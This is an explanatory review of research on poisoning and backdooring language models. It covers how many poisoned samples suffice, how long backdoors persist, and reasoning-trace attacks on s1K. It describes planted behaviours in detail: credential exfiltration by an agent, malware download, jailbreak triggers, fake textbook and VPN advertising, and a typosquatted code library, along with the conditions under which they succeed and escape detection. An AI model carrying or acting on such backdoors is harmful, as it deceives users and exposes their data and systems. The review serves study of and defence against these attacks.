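The clearest figures come from a second experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, again for one epoch. The batch size was one, so each poisoned sample had its own training step. At all three sizes, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. Because of the cost, they ran most of the settings at 100,000 only once and the others two or three times, so dataset size could still have a modest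 effect. But the results rule out anything close to proportional growth, which would have required thousands of poisoned samples in the largest set.

For a given model, behaviour and training recipe, the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant across dataset sizes. It changed with the learning rate and with the position of the poisoned samples in the training data.

### The log log n trend

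Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that relate the ASR to the poison count, β, and the number of training examples, n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of arithmetic operations, powers and logarithms for a simple expression that fits the results. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, the search produced

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

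With no poisoned samples the exponent is 1 and the ASR is 2/n, which is practically zero. Each further sample multiplies the exponent by 0.9. As the exponent shrinks towards zero, the ASR approaches 1. Solving for the number of samples needed to reach a given ASR gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

The size of the dataset appears only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives 35 poisoned samples in a set of 10,000, 37 in a set of 100,000 and 43 in a set of a billion. Squaring the size of the dataset adds only about seven samples. The formula for Llama has nearly the same form:

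ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

In the formula for Pythia, n does not appear at all.

The formulas are a better guide to the overall trend than to exact numbers. The formula for GPT-3.5-Turbo predicts that about 35 poisoned samples are enough to pass 80% ASR, but in the experiments it took 50 to 90. Rounding could explain much of the difference, because a base of 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, would raise the figure for 10,000 examples from 35 to 59. The Llama formula cannot give an ASR above 86%, though the model described above reached 96%. The figure for a billion examples is an extrapolation, since the largest dataset in the experiments had 100,000.

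Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the range they tested. Adding or removing a few results, or changing which operations the search can use, can produce a different formula. One of their rules for choosing a formula was that it should contain n, so finding n in the two fine-tuning formulas is weak evidence that dataset size has even this small effect. A number of poisoned samples that grows very slowly with n fits the data about as well as a constant number.

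### How long the backdoors last

A backdoor that appears after a small number of samples may disappear with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the ASR fell slowly. It started close to 100% in every case, but how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind of backdoor lasts longest.

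Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-Turbo models on 10,000 examples each, with 90 poisoned examples for one model and 180 for the other. They then trained both models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for alignment training in which German output represented harmful output. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the ASR close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

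These tests favour the defender, because the corrective examples taught the opposite of what the backdoor did. Safety training already teaches refusal, so it would also work against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not have examples that counter it. Zhang and colleagues' chatbot training did not target gibberish, and the gibberish attack survived it. If fine-tuning on a small reasoning set is the last step before a model is used, there is no later training that could remove a backdoor.

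### Counts for other behaviours

The backdoors in the original study were simple, and Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Several groups have since tried other behaviours, and their results mostly confirm that the amount of clean data matters little. The number of poisoned samples needed, however, ranges from about 50 to over 1,000.

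Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned samples that depended little on the size of the dataset or the model. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned sample paired a harmful request and a trigger with a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. Above the threshold, the models agreed to nearly every triggered request. The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, up to about 80% of the time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to agree and then stop.

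*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning on mathematics, using an attack that makes a model reveal proprietary examples from its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned samples, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights reproduced training text almost word for word at a low but steady rate of 6.5% to 7.5%, whether the set had 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. For a Llama model on a different set, the rate was 6.0% to 6.3%. Without poison, both models stayed below 2%. A larger Qwen model had about the same rate with 50 poisoned samples (8.8%) as with 100 (8.4%).

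*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher threshold. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to work as an agent. Once the date reached a chosen year, the model was supposed to carry out the user's request as normal and also send the user's credentials to the attacker. They trained 161 versions of the model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but installation was common from about 1,000. When they grouped the runs by poison share instead of count, they found no steady trend.

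Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs on identical data with different random seeds ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single successful or failed run at a given number of poisoned samples is therefore poor evidence about the threshold.

The one clear effect of the clean examples in *SilentCall* was to keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 produced models that misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 successful runs with more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 did.

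We can't tell why this backdoor took 750 or more poisoned examples when others took 50 to 100. The behaviour is more complicated, but the model and training recipe were also different. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the evidence that the required number of poisoned examples stays constant is narrower here than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

Pretraining shows a similar gap between easy and hard behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program, and it had to survive SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a task produced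 the malicious command, which is a generous measure but a fair one for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

They lowered the poison share for a model with 4 billion weights, using a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text. The ASR was 20.0% at a share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the slight rise at the lowest share to noise, since each figure comes from a single run. That share still meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, yet the backdoor was very weak. It had not vanished, because the ASR was zero without the trigger. The results show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack. Because all the runs used the same amount of text, the number of poisoned documents fell in proportion to the share, so the results don't show whether this backdoor would need more of them in a larger corpus.

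Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger that can occur naturally in file names, the ASR was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the rise came from model size alone. This supports the idea that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples helped offset the dilution when Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together.

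### When the share matters

The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which studied a bias without a trigger. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism, and had it answer ordinary questions briefly. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject, but students trained on the remaining answers still named it as a favourite. In one experiment, they trained Gemma-3 on these answers mixed with clean ones in different proportions. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases.

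The difference probably arises because one kind of poison has a trigger and the other does not. Clean examples almost never contain a secret trigger phrase, so training on more of them does little to weaken the model's response to it. In Draganov and colleagues' experiment, the poison altered the model's answers to questions of every kind, and each clean answer to a question of the same kind weakened that effect. A bias on a narrow topic could behave like either case. If the rest of the dataset rarely touches the topic, adding clean examples may do as little to weaken the bias as it does with a secret phrase, but this experiment did not test that.

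The share also matters for an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It followed a power law in the poison share ε,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Their simplest theoretical case shows why a tiny share does so little. Training on a mixture with share ε moves the weights away from their best values by an amount proportional to ε. At the best values the loss is at the bottom of a valley, where a small sideways move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance. The damage then grows as ε², so a tenth of the share does a hundredth of the damage. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers,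 and most of their paper is about why. They did not test backdoors, and they used larger shares than studies of backdoors do. But their result fits the same explanation, since the clean examples train exactly the ability that the poison damages.

In some cases, more clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A Qwen student with 8 billion weights, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German,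 so the extra steps were not the cause. With the clean data fixed at 100,000 lists, the student needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The task is the more prominent feature, so the student connects German with the task, and nothing happens in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their model, the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

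L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants, with a much smaller than c. As the clean data grows, the last term disappears and L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the poison count. With c set at 1,500, a value Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, that limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 for 5,000.

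This formula predicts that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant once there is plenty of contrasting clean data. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always included such data, either harmful requests without the trigger or English answers to ordinary questions, which may be why adding more made so little difference. However, the formula leaves out some of what happens in training. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, extra clean data weakened the backdoor again when the poison became so sparse that an average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

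The kind of clean data also mattered. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the student gave no German answers. So a developer who tested the 5,000 suspect lists alone, or mixed them only with unrelated data, would have found nothing wrong.

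## What does a fixed number of poisoned samples mean for a set of a thousand?

If a backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned samples in any dataset, an attacker who needs 30 samples to poison a large dataset also needs about 30 to poison a small one. The constant count mainly makes large datasets more vulnerable than expected, since dilution was supposed to protect them. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset also gives an attacker more places to insert text.

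In a small set, the same 30 samples are also harder to hide. Suppose someone reads 50 random examples and would recognise a poisoned one. They have a 79% chance of finding at least one if 30 of 1,000 samples are poisoned, but under 2% if 34 of 100,000 are. General damage to a model also grows with the poisoned share, as Halder and colleagues found in pretraining, so side effects are more likely to show with a small set. A small set could still be easier to poison because developers train on it several times over.

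### Thirty samples in a thousand

The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments, ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), can be solved for the poison count β:

β = ln[ln n / ln(0.86/ASR)] / ln(1/0.86)

For an ASR of 80%, ln(0.86/0.8) is 0.0723. In a set of 1,000, ln n is 6.91. Dividing 6.91 by 0.0723 gives about 95.5, whose natural logarithm is 4.56. Dividing that by ln(1/0.86), which is 0.151, gives about 30 samples, or 3% of the set. In a set of 100,000, the same steps give about 34 samples, or 0.034%. If the required share stayed at 3%, the larger set would need 3,000.

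| Poisoned samples | ASR from the formula, n = 1,000 | ASR from the formula, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

The small set is somewhat easier to poison when there are few poisoned samples, but the gap closes quickly as more are added. Ten samples are not enough for a reliable backdoor in either set.

These figures are rough. The similar formula for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gives about 32 samples at this size, underestimated the measured count by a wide margin. The Llama formula counts only the triggered samples, so an attacker who also had to supply the matching refusals would add about 60 examples to the thousand.

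*AutoBackdoor* (2025) gives a separate check at this size, comparing five ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give biased recommendations. The training sets contained 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned samples, or 1% to 20% of the total. With 10 samples the ASR was 52% to 61%, far above the 19% the formula predicts, though a clean model may sometimes make the same recommendation. With 50 samples it was 58% to 78%, below the predicted 86%. Four of the five methods passed 80% between 50 and 100 samples, and the fifth between 100 and 200. For a set of a thousand, 50 to 100 poisoned samples is therefore as plausible an estimate as 30.

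### Exposures and tokens

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained the model on each poisoned sample only once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on s1K for 5 epochs with a batch size of 16, or 315 steps in all. Ten tampered traces would therefore get 50 exposures in total, or 150 over LIMO's 15 epochs.

The exposures would also be spread out, because random shuffling would usually put the ten traces in different batches. About 47 of the 315 steps would include at least one. A Llama run on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 32 has only about 32 steps, and 30 poisoned samples would appear in about 20 of them. If Souly and colleagues are right that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, ten traces in s1K may have a larger effect than their number suggests.

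Reasoning traces are also long. The examples in s1K contain 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 each, so ten of them contain about 47,000 tokens, and training for five epochs repeats these for a total of about 235,000. The 250 documents that backdoored the pretrained models contained 420,000 tokens. The total for ten examples depends on their subject, since geometry examples average about 5,100 tokens and computer science examples about 1,900.

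The token comparison probably makes the attacker's position look stronger than it is. Much of each poisoned pretraining document was gibberish, the behaviour the model was meant to learn. A tampered trace might contain one altered passage in thousands of tokens of ordinary working, and the model would learn anything unusual only from that passage. Tokens may not be the right measure, though, since Tan, Huang and Li installed a backdoor using about 50 samples with one-word replies.

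Part of a trace may never reach the model if the developer limits the length of training examples. When Muennighoff and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 tokens, it cut off the end of 74% of the examples. The resulting model scored 30.0% on the 2024 AIME instead of 50.0%, so developers have a good reason to keep traces whole. A developer short of memory might still cut them, which would remove any tampering near the end.

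### The learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the s1 recipe, it rises to 0.00001 over the first 16 steps and then falls gradually to zero. Souly and colleagues trained Llama at a constant 0.00005. The s1 peak is a fifth of that rate, and the average over the s1 run is about a tenth.

Adding up the learning rate over all the steps gives a crude comparison of the two recipes. For s1, 315 steps at an average of 0.000005 come to about 0.0016. For Llama with 1,000 examples, 32 steps at 0.00005 also come to about 0.0016. By this measure, five epochs at the low rate amount to one epoch at the high rate, and the repetition gains the attacker nothing. The first two epochs account for about two thirds of the s1 total and the last for less than 2%, so the fifth exposure to a tampered trace would add little.

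Under the measure, halving the learning rate should double the number of samples needed, but experiments suggest a weaker effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,000 examples and varied the learning-rate multiplier, a setting in OpenAI's service that scales an undisclosed base rate. They needed 20 poisoned samples to pass 80% ASR when the multiplier was 16 and 90 samples when it was 1, so a sixteenfold cut in the rate raised the count only 4.5 times. Llama also needed more samples at lower rates.

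If Llama followed the GPT-3.5-Turbo pattern, a learning rate ten times lower would raise the 30 samples to about 100 exposures, which 20 traces would supply in five epochs. This estimate extrapolates from another extrapolation, and it ignores that s1's model is four times the size of the Llama model. Still, the two calculations give 20 to 30 traces for an easily learned backdoor, not far below the single-epoch figure, so the effects of repetition and the low learning rate would largely cancel out.

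### The order of the training data

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the poisoned samples matters. They trained Llama with the samples mixed in at random, all at the beginning, or all at the end, and the attack worked best with random mixing. When the samples came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and the attack needed fewer samples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. The researchers had no good explanation for this difference but suspected that clean training somehow makes the behaviour harder to learn. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, poisoned samples at the end failed because the last steps barely changed the weights.

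The results for poison placed at the beginning of training are unclear. According to the appendix's text, 20 samples are enough there, but according to its captions, the same placement is mostly ineffective. According to both, enough clean training afterwards brings the ASR close to zero. One caption lists that training as 100,000 examples or 32,000 steps, but 100,000 examples at a batch size of 32 would be only about 3,100 steps.

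An attacker who only publishes a dataset doesn't control the order of the samples if developers shuffle them. But training for several epochs still spreads the poison out, because every tampered trace appears in each epoch. In the s1 recipe, each trace appears once every 63 steps on average, so there is never a long stretch of clean training in which the poison's effect could fade.

Research on memorisation suggests that this regular repetition matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some of them up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models memorised text better from the smaller corpus, and they could forget text that stopped appearing partway through training. Backdoors may not follow the same pattern as verbatim memorisation, because a backdoor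 has to work on new inputs.

### Repeated samples and new ones

In a count of exposures, five passes over one tampered trace equal one pass over five different ones. Nobody has tested whether the two have the same effect when training on reasoning traces, but there is some evidence from other kinds of training.

Training for more epochs can make an attack succeed that would otherwise fail. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports on models that describe program code in words. With a poison share of 0.05%, two of these models had an average ASR below 0.01% for the first three epochs, after which it rose considerably. For one model and type of trigger, however, the ASR fell between epochs 7 and 10. The paper suggests that the model had memorised the poisoned samples whole and no longer recognised the trigger in unfamiliar code. Using different samples with the same trigger would make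 such memorisation less likely.

When there are plenty of poisoned samples, training for more epochs adds little to the attack success rate. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) poisoned 1% of a training set of about 52,000 instructions. The attack success rate was 93% after two epochs and levelled off at about 97% after four.

The experiment closest in setup to training on s1K is in Lelle's (2026) *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle used 546 clean examples to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. The backdoor was intended to make the model label any prompt with the trigger as harmless. Training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 16, or between five and six epochs. With 10 poisoned samples, the ASR was 2%. It averaged 31% with 15 samples, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24, over three random seeds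 each. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 95% throughout. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights was easier to poison, with an ASR of 58% with 5 samples and nearly 100% with 15.

These counts are well below the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5-Turbo needed in one epoch, which is consistent with repetition helping. But Lelle also used a learning rate of 0.0002, twenty times s1's peak, and the model only had to produce one word. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Lelle trained a small set of added weights with LoRA, which usually calls for a higher rate. When Lelle halved the capacity of those weights, the smaller model's average ASR with 25 samples fell from 100% to 53%.

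Studies of how models learn facts disagree about how much variety in the training text helps. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of open models on 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical cases. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.2% on multiple-choice questions about the documents when the originals were repeated, 37.5% when nine paraphrases of each were mixed in, and 42.3% when the originals were replaced altogether with textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about the same material. An earlier study they cite raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6% by rewording them. Lee, Huang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to batch size, since paraphrasing helped only when batches were small. Because s1's batches are small, an attacker might gain something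 by varying the tampered traces rather than repeating them.

Each further repetition also tends to add less. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, for passages repeated between 2 and 900 times in the training data, the fraction a model could reproduce rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. On such a curve, going from 10 exposures to 50 adds about as much as going from 50 to 250.

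### Short replies and long traces

Most of these counts come from backdoors with short outputs, such as a single label, a brief answer in German or a reply to a harmful request. A long trace could be harder to learn from. Kopiczko and colleagues measured a near-complete match with the training traces after 16 epochs, but it built up slowly. For Olmo3-7B, the match was 76% of tokens after one epoch, 84% after four and 92% after eight, and it hardly depended on the number of traces. A model trained with the five-epoch s1 recipe may therefore learn a tampered passage only partly, while one trained for LIMO's fifteen epochs would come close to memorizing it word for word.

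*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found that long traces need repetition. Qwen3-14B-Base did much better after eight epochs on 2,500 traces than after one epoch on 20,000, with the same batch size and number of steps. It did better still after eight epochs on all 20,000, with larger batches to keep the number of steps the same.

Whether a tampered trace needs more exposures than a short reply probably depends on what the attacker changes. A recurring remark in otherwise normal working could be as easy to learn as a one-word reply, while a new way of reasoning might take many more examples. Almost all the counts above also come from attacks that put a trigger in the question, which clean-label poisoning doesn't allow. Chaudhari and colleagues tested clean-label attacks on reasoning datasets.

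## What happened when researchers poisoned s1K?

Chaudhari and colleagues altered ten of the thousand traces in s1K, trained a model on the set, and asked it how to study organic chemistry. In 79% of its answers, the model recommended a textbook that does not exist. The backdoor experiments would suggest that an attack needs 20 to 30 altered traces, but this one used only ten and no trigger phrase. False beliefs were harder to plant than advertisements, with success rates of 22% and 43%. The only other published attack on s1K seems to be in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), where 30 poisoned samples had no effect and even 210 seldom changed the model's final answers.

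### Ten chemistry traces

The ten tampered traces were solutions to organic chemistry problems. One problem asks which of three compounds would work best in a particular reaction. The tampered trace still solves the problem and reaches the original answer, but along the way it turns to another subject, such as the merits of the textbook. Chaudhari and colleagues produced this extra material by instructing a reasoning model to show the behaviour they wanted to plant, asking it questions on the topic they wanted to influence, and keeping its reasoning.

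Chaudhari and colleagues inserted this foreign reasoning in two ways. In the first, they appended it to the chemistry trace, which made the trace much longer and changed the subject abruptly. In the second, they used a language model to merge the two into one continuous trace of about the usual length. The merged traces worked at least as well and were harder to detect, so the researchers used them in most of their later experiments.

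The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for three epochs with the usual s1 settings, so each of the ten traces was used three times, for 30 exposures in total. They say they used s1K, but the original traces they print open in the conversational style typical of DeepSeek R1, so they may have used s1K-1.1.

To measure success, the researchers asked each model 100 questions on the target topic, none of which appeared in the training data. A brief recommendation counted as much as an emphatic one. The untrained model never showed any of the four behaviours they planted through s1K. Two of these concern VPNs, which send a user's internet traffic through an encrypted connection. The table gives the results for merged traces and for an experiment on programming.

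| Planted behaviour | Tampered traces | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an invented chemistry textbook | 10 of 1,000 (chemistry) | 79% |
| Treating aromaticity as a property of benzene-like rings alone | 10 of 1,000 (chemistry) | 43% |
| Recommending NordVPN, a commercial VPN | 10 of 1,000 (chemistry) | 69% |
| Overstating the anonymity that a VPN provides | 10 of 1,000 (chemistry) | 22% |
| Importing an unverified code library | 200 of 20,000 (programming) | 98% |

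The figures for the textbook and aromaticity are averages over three training runs, which differed by only a point or two. The choice of test questions is a larger source of error. With 100 questions, every figure except the 98% has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points either way.

For the textbook, joining the traces end to end worked as well as merging them (78.7%), but it worked less well for aromaticity (34.3%). Chaudhari and colleagues think that false ideas are harder to plant than an invented book because only the false ideas compete with correct information from pretraining.

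The 43% for aromaticity may also overstate how often the model got its chemistry wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues print two examples. In one, the model wrongly says that the cyclopentadienyl anion, a five-membered ring, is not aromatic because only benzene-like structures are. In the other, it correctly says that cyclooctatetraene is not aromatic, but gives the same bad reason. A model could repeat the planted idea and still give the right answer in many such cases.

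The two VPN experiments tested whether chemistry traces could influence answers on an unrelated subject. The NordVPN advertisement worked nearly as well as the textbook advertisement, while the false idea about VPNs worked about half as well as the one about aromaticity. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that false ideas benefit more than advertisements from a related subject. But the experiments changed the false idea along with the subject, and misconceptions about VPNs may be harder to plant than misconceptions about aromaticity. The advertisements differed too, since the model's pretraining data probably included text about NordVPN and could not have included any about the textbook.

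### What the model saw in training

These behaviours transfer to tasks that appear in the training traces but not in the questions or final answers, although Chaudhari and colleagues describe the tasks as never appearing in the training data. The foreign reasoning was about textbooks or online privacy, and supervised fine-tuning trains a student on every token of a trace. When the researchers joined two traces end to end, the student was trained to reason about a privacy question directly after a chemistry problem.

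The experiments therefore show that a passage in the middle of a trace can affect a model's final answers on the subject of that passage, even if no final answer in the training data mentions that subject. They don't show that a model can learn to recommend a VPN from reasoning that is only about chemistry. The effect they do show is nearly as useful to an attacker, since the questions and answers still look clean.

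The two chemistry behaviours never appeared in answers to 100 questions on other topics, such as physics and mathematics. But a side effect seems most likely when a user asks for help with a chemistry problem, because the textbook came up in training while the student was solving one. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report how often the textbook came up in such cases. Their results include no figure for the VPN behaviours on other topics, though a model that had learned to mention NordVPN during chemistry problems would be easy to notice. GPQA includes chemistry questions, so anyone who read the model's working on them might find the advertisement.

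### The code experiment

For the programming experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues took 20,000 coding examples from OpenThoughts-114k and altered 200 of them (1%). They chose the 200 at random from many kinds of programming task but excluded the attack's target, web scraping, which is the automatic extraction of information from web pages. Python programmers commonly use a library called Beautiful Soup for web scraping, but the poisoned model imported an unverified library with a nearly identical name in 98% of its programs. If an attacker published malicious code under that name, people who installed the library to run the model's program would install the attacker's code.

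In one printed example, the real library appears in the model's trace but is then dismissed as the older version. Someone reading the trace to check the program might well find this convincing.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the high success rate to the distinctive, predictable form of an import statement and to the variety of tasks among the tampered traces. The student also trained on twenty times as many tampered traces as in the s1K experiments. We can't tell from this experiment which of these factors mattered, or whether ten traces would have been enough.

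### Share, epochs, model size and thinking length

When Chaudhari and colleagues varied the share of poisoned traces in s1K, the attack success rate rose from zero with clean data to over 80% with 2% poisoned, or 20 traces. The textbook advertisement had already reached 79% with ten poisoned traces, so the next ten probably added little for that behaviour.

The ASR also rose steeply over the first epochs of training and levelled off around the third or fourth, after 30 to 40 exposures. Benchmark scores followed a similar course, so stopping early to limit the damage would also lose much of the benefit of training. Nobody seems to have published an attack on LIMO, which Ye and colleagues trained on for 15 epochs. If the ASR levels off as early there, most of the additional exposures would make little difference.

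When Chaudhari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the poisoned set, the attack success rate (ASR) generally rose with model size. It was still 60% for a model with 3 billion parameters, so small models can pick up the behaviour too. The training lowered the benchmark scores of the two smallest models and raised those of the two largest.

To test whether a model is more likely to catch a planted error when it can reason for longer, Chaudhari and colleagues varied the limit on its reasoning tokens. The advertisement's ASR stayed at about 80% whatever the limit, which is unsurprising, since a recommendation contains no contradiction for the model to find. For the false idea, the ASR fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then rose again from 4,096. The researchers interpret this as the model first correcting itself, then returning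 to the error as it reasons further. With only 100 test questions, a dip of this size could also be due to chance.

### Effects of further training

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether training on other data after s1K removes a planted behaviour. They trained the poisoned 14-billion-parameter model for three more epochs on a clean set of the same size, drawn from OpenThoughts, and the attack success rate fell from 81% to 80%. They also tried combining the new data with the original dataset, which gave 83%, but by their description that mixture still contained the tampered traces, so it is a weak test of persistence.

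The researchers take the result for clean data as evidence that the model had learned the behaviour as a concept rather than a surface pattern. A simpler explanation is that general reasoning examples seldom ask for a product recommendation, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to such requests. Souly and colleagues likewise found that backdoors faded slowly under ordinary clean training and quickly under examples that taught the opposite behaviour. Nobody has tried the equivalent here, training the poisoned model on a few dozen honest answers about textbooks or VPNs.

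Preference training did more but had a serious drawback. Chaudhari and colleagues applied DPO to a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

| 3-billion-weight model | ASR | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on poisoned s1K | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| After one epoch of DPO | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| After two epochs of DPO | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

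A fall of nine points on 100 questions is close to what chance could produce, but the fall of 12.6 points on MATH500, a larger test, is much less likely to be chance. The second epoch seems to have damaged the model in general, and the planted behaviour declined along with everything else, so a developer would be unlikely to choose this as a remedy. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment on the larger, 14-billion-weight model, so we don't know from it how that model would respond.

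### Swapping one problem for another

Foerster and colleagues tried to make a model solve the wrong problem. Several of them, including Chaudhari, also worked on *Thought-Transfer*, so neither study is an independent check on the other.

The researchers wrote four similar arithmetic problems. The first asks for the last three digits of x!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to x. The others ask for the last three digits of a product of Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. In each poisoned sample, the trace starts on one problem, wrongly states that it is equivalent to the next, and solves that one instead. The question and the correct final answer stay the same. Some samples lead from the first problem to the second, others from the second to the third, and others from the third to the fourth. The researchers hoped the student would chain these steps together, so that no single sample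 would need to show where the reasoning was meant to end up.

The researchers added the poisoned samples to s1K instead of altering existing examples, and used LoRA to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data. They tested the model on 400 new questions, 100 for each problem. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on a different problem from the one in the question, and an answer as diverted only if it was recognisably about a different problem.

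| Poisoned samples added | Poison share | Traces diverted | Answers diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 23.8% | 5.5% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.8% | 4.5% |
| 150 | 13.0% | 58.0% | 11.8% |
| 180 | 15.3% | 57.5% | 13.0% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.8% | 14.0% |

(The counts assume three groups of samples, as in the researchers' own calculation of the poison share. One of their tables lists four groups, which would make the range 40 to 280.)

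The percentages for traces include questions from the fourth problem, which was the end of the chain and so could not lead to another. Without those questions, the highest figure rises from 63.8% to 85%. However, the model went through all three steps of the chain in at most 3% of the cases where it could have. With 210 poisoned samples, the attack diverted 41.3% of traces and 9.3% of answers on one set of programming problems, and 35.8% of traces and 8.3% of answers on another.

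Accuracy was a poor way to detect the attack. The model gave the correct number for 73% of the questions with 30 poisoned samples and 68% with 210, although with 210 most of its traces ended on the wrong problem. This was partly because the diversion left many answers unaffected, and partly because the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in 000 from x = 15 onwards, so a model can solve the second instead of the first and still give the right number.

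Ten tampered traces worked well for the textbook recommendation, but 30 poisoned samples had no effect here. The 30 were split among three steps, so each step had only ten. The behaviour was also harder to learn, because the student had to abandon a problem it could solve instead of just adding a recommendation to an otherwise normal answer.

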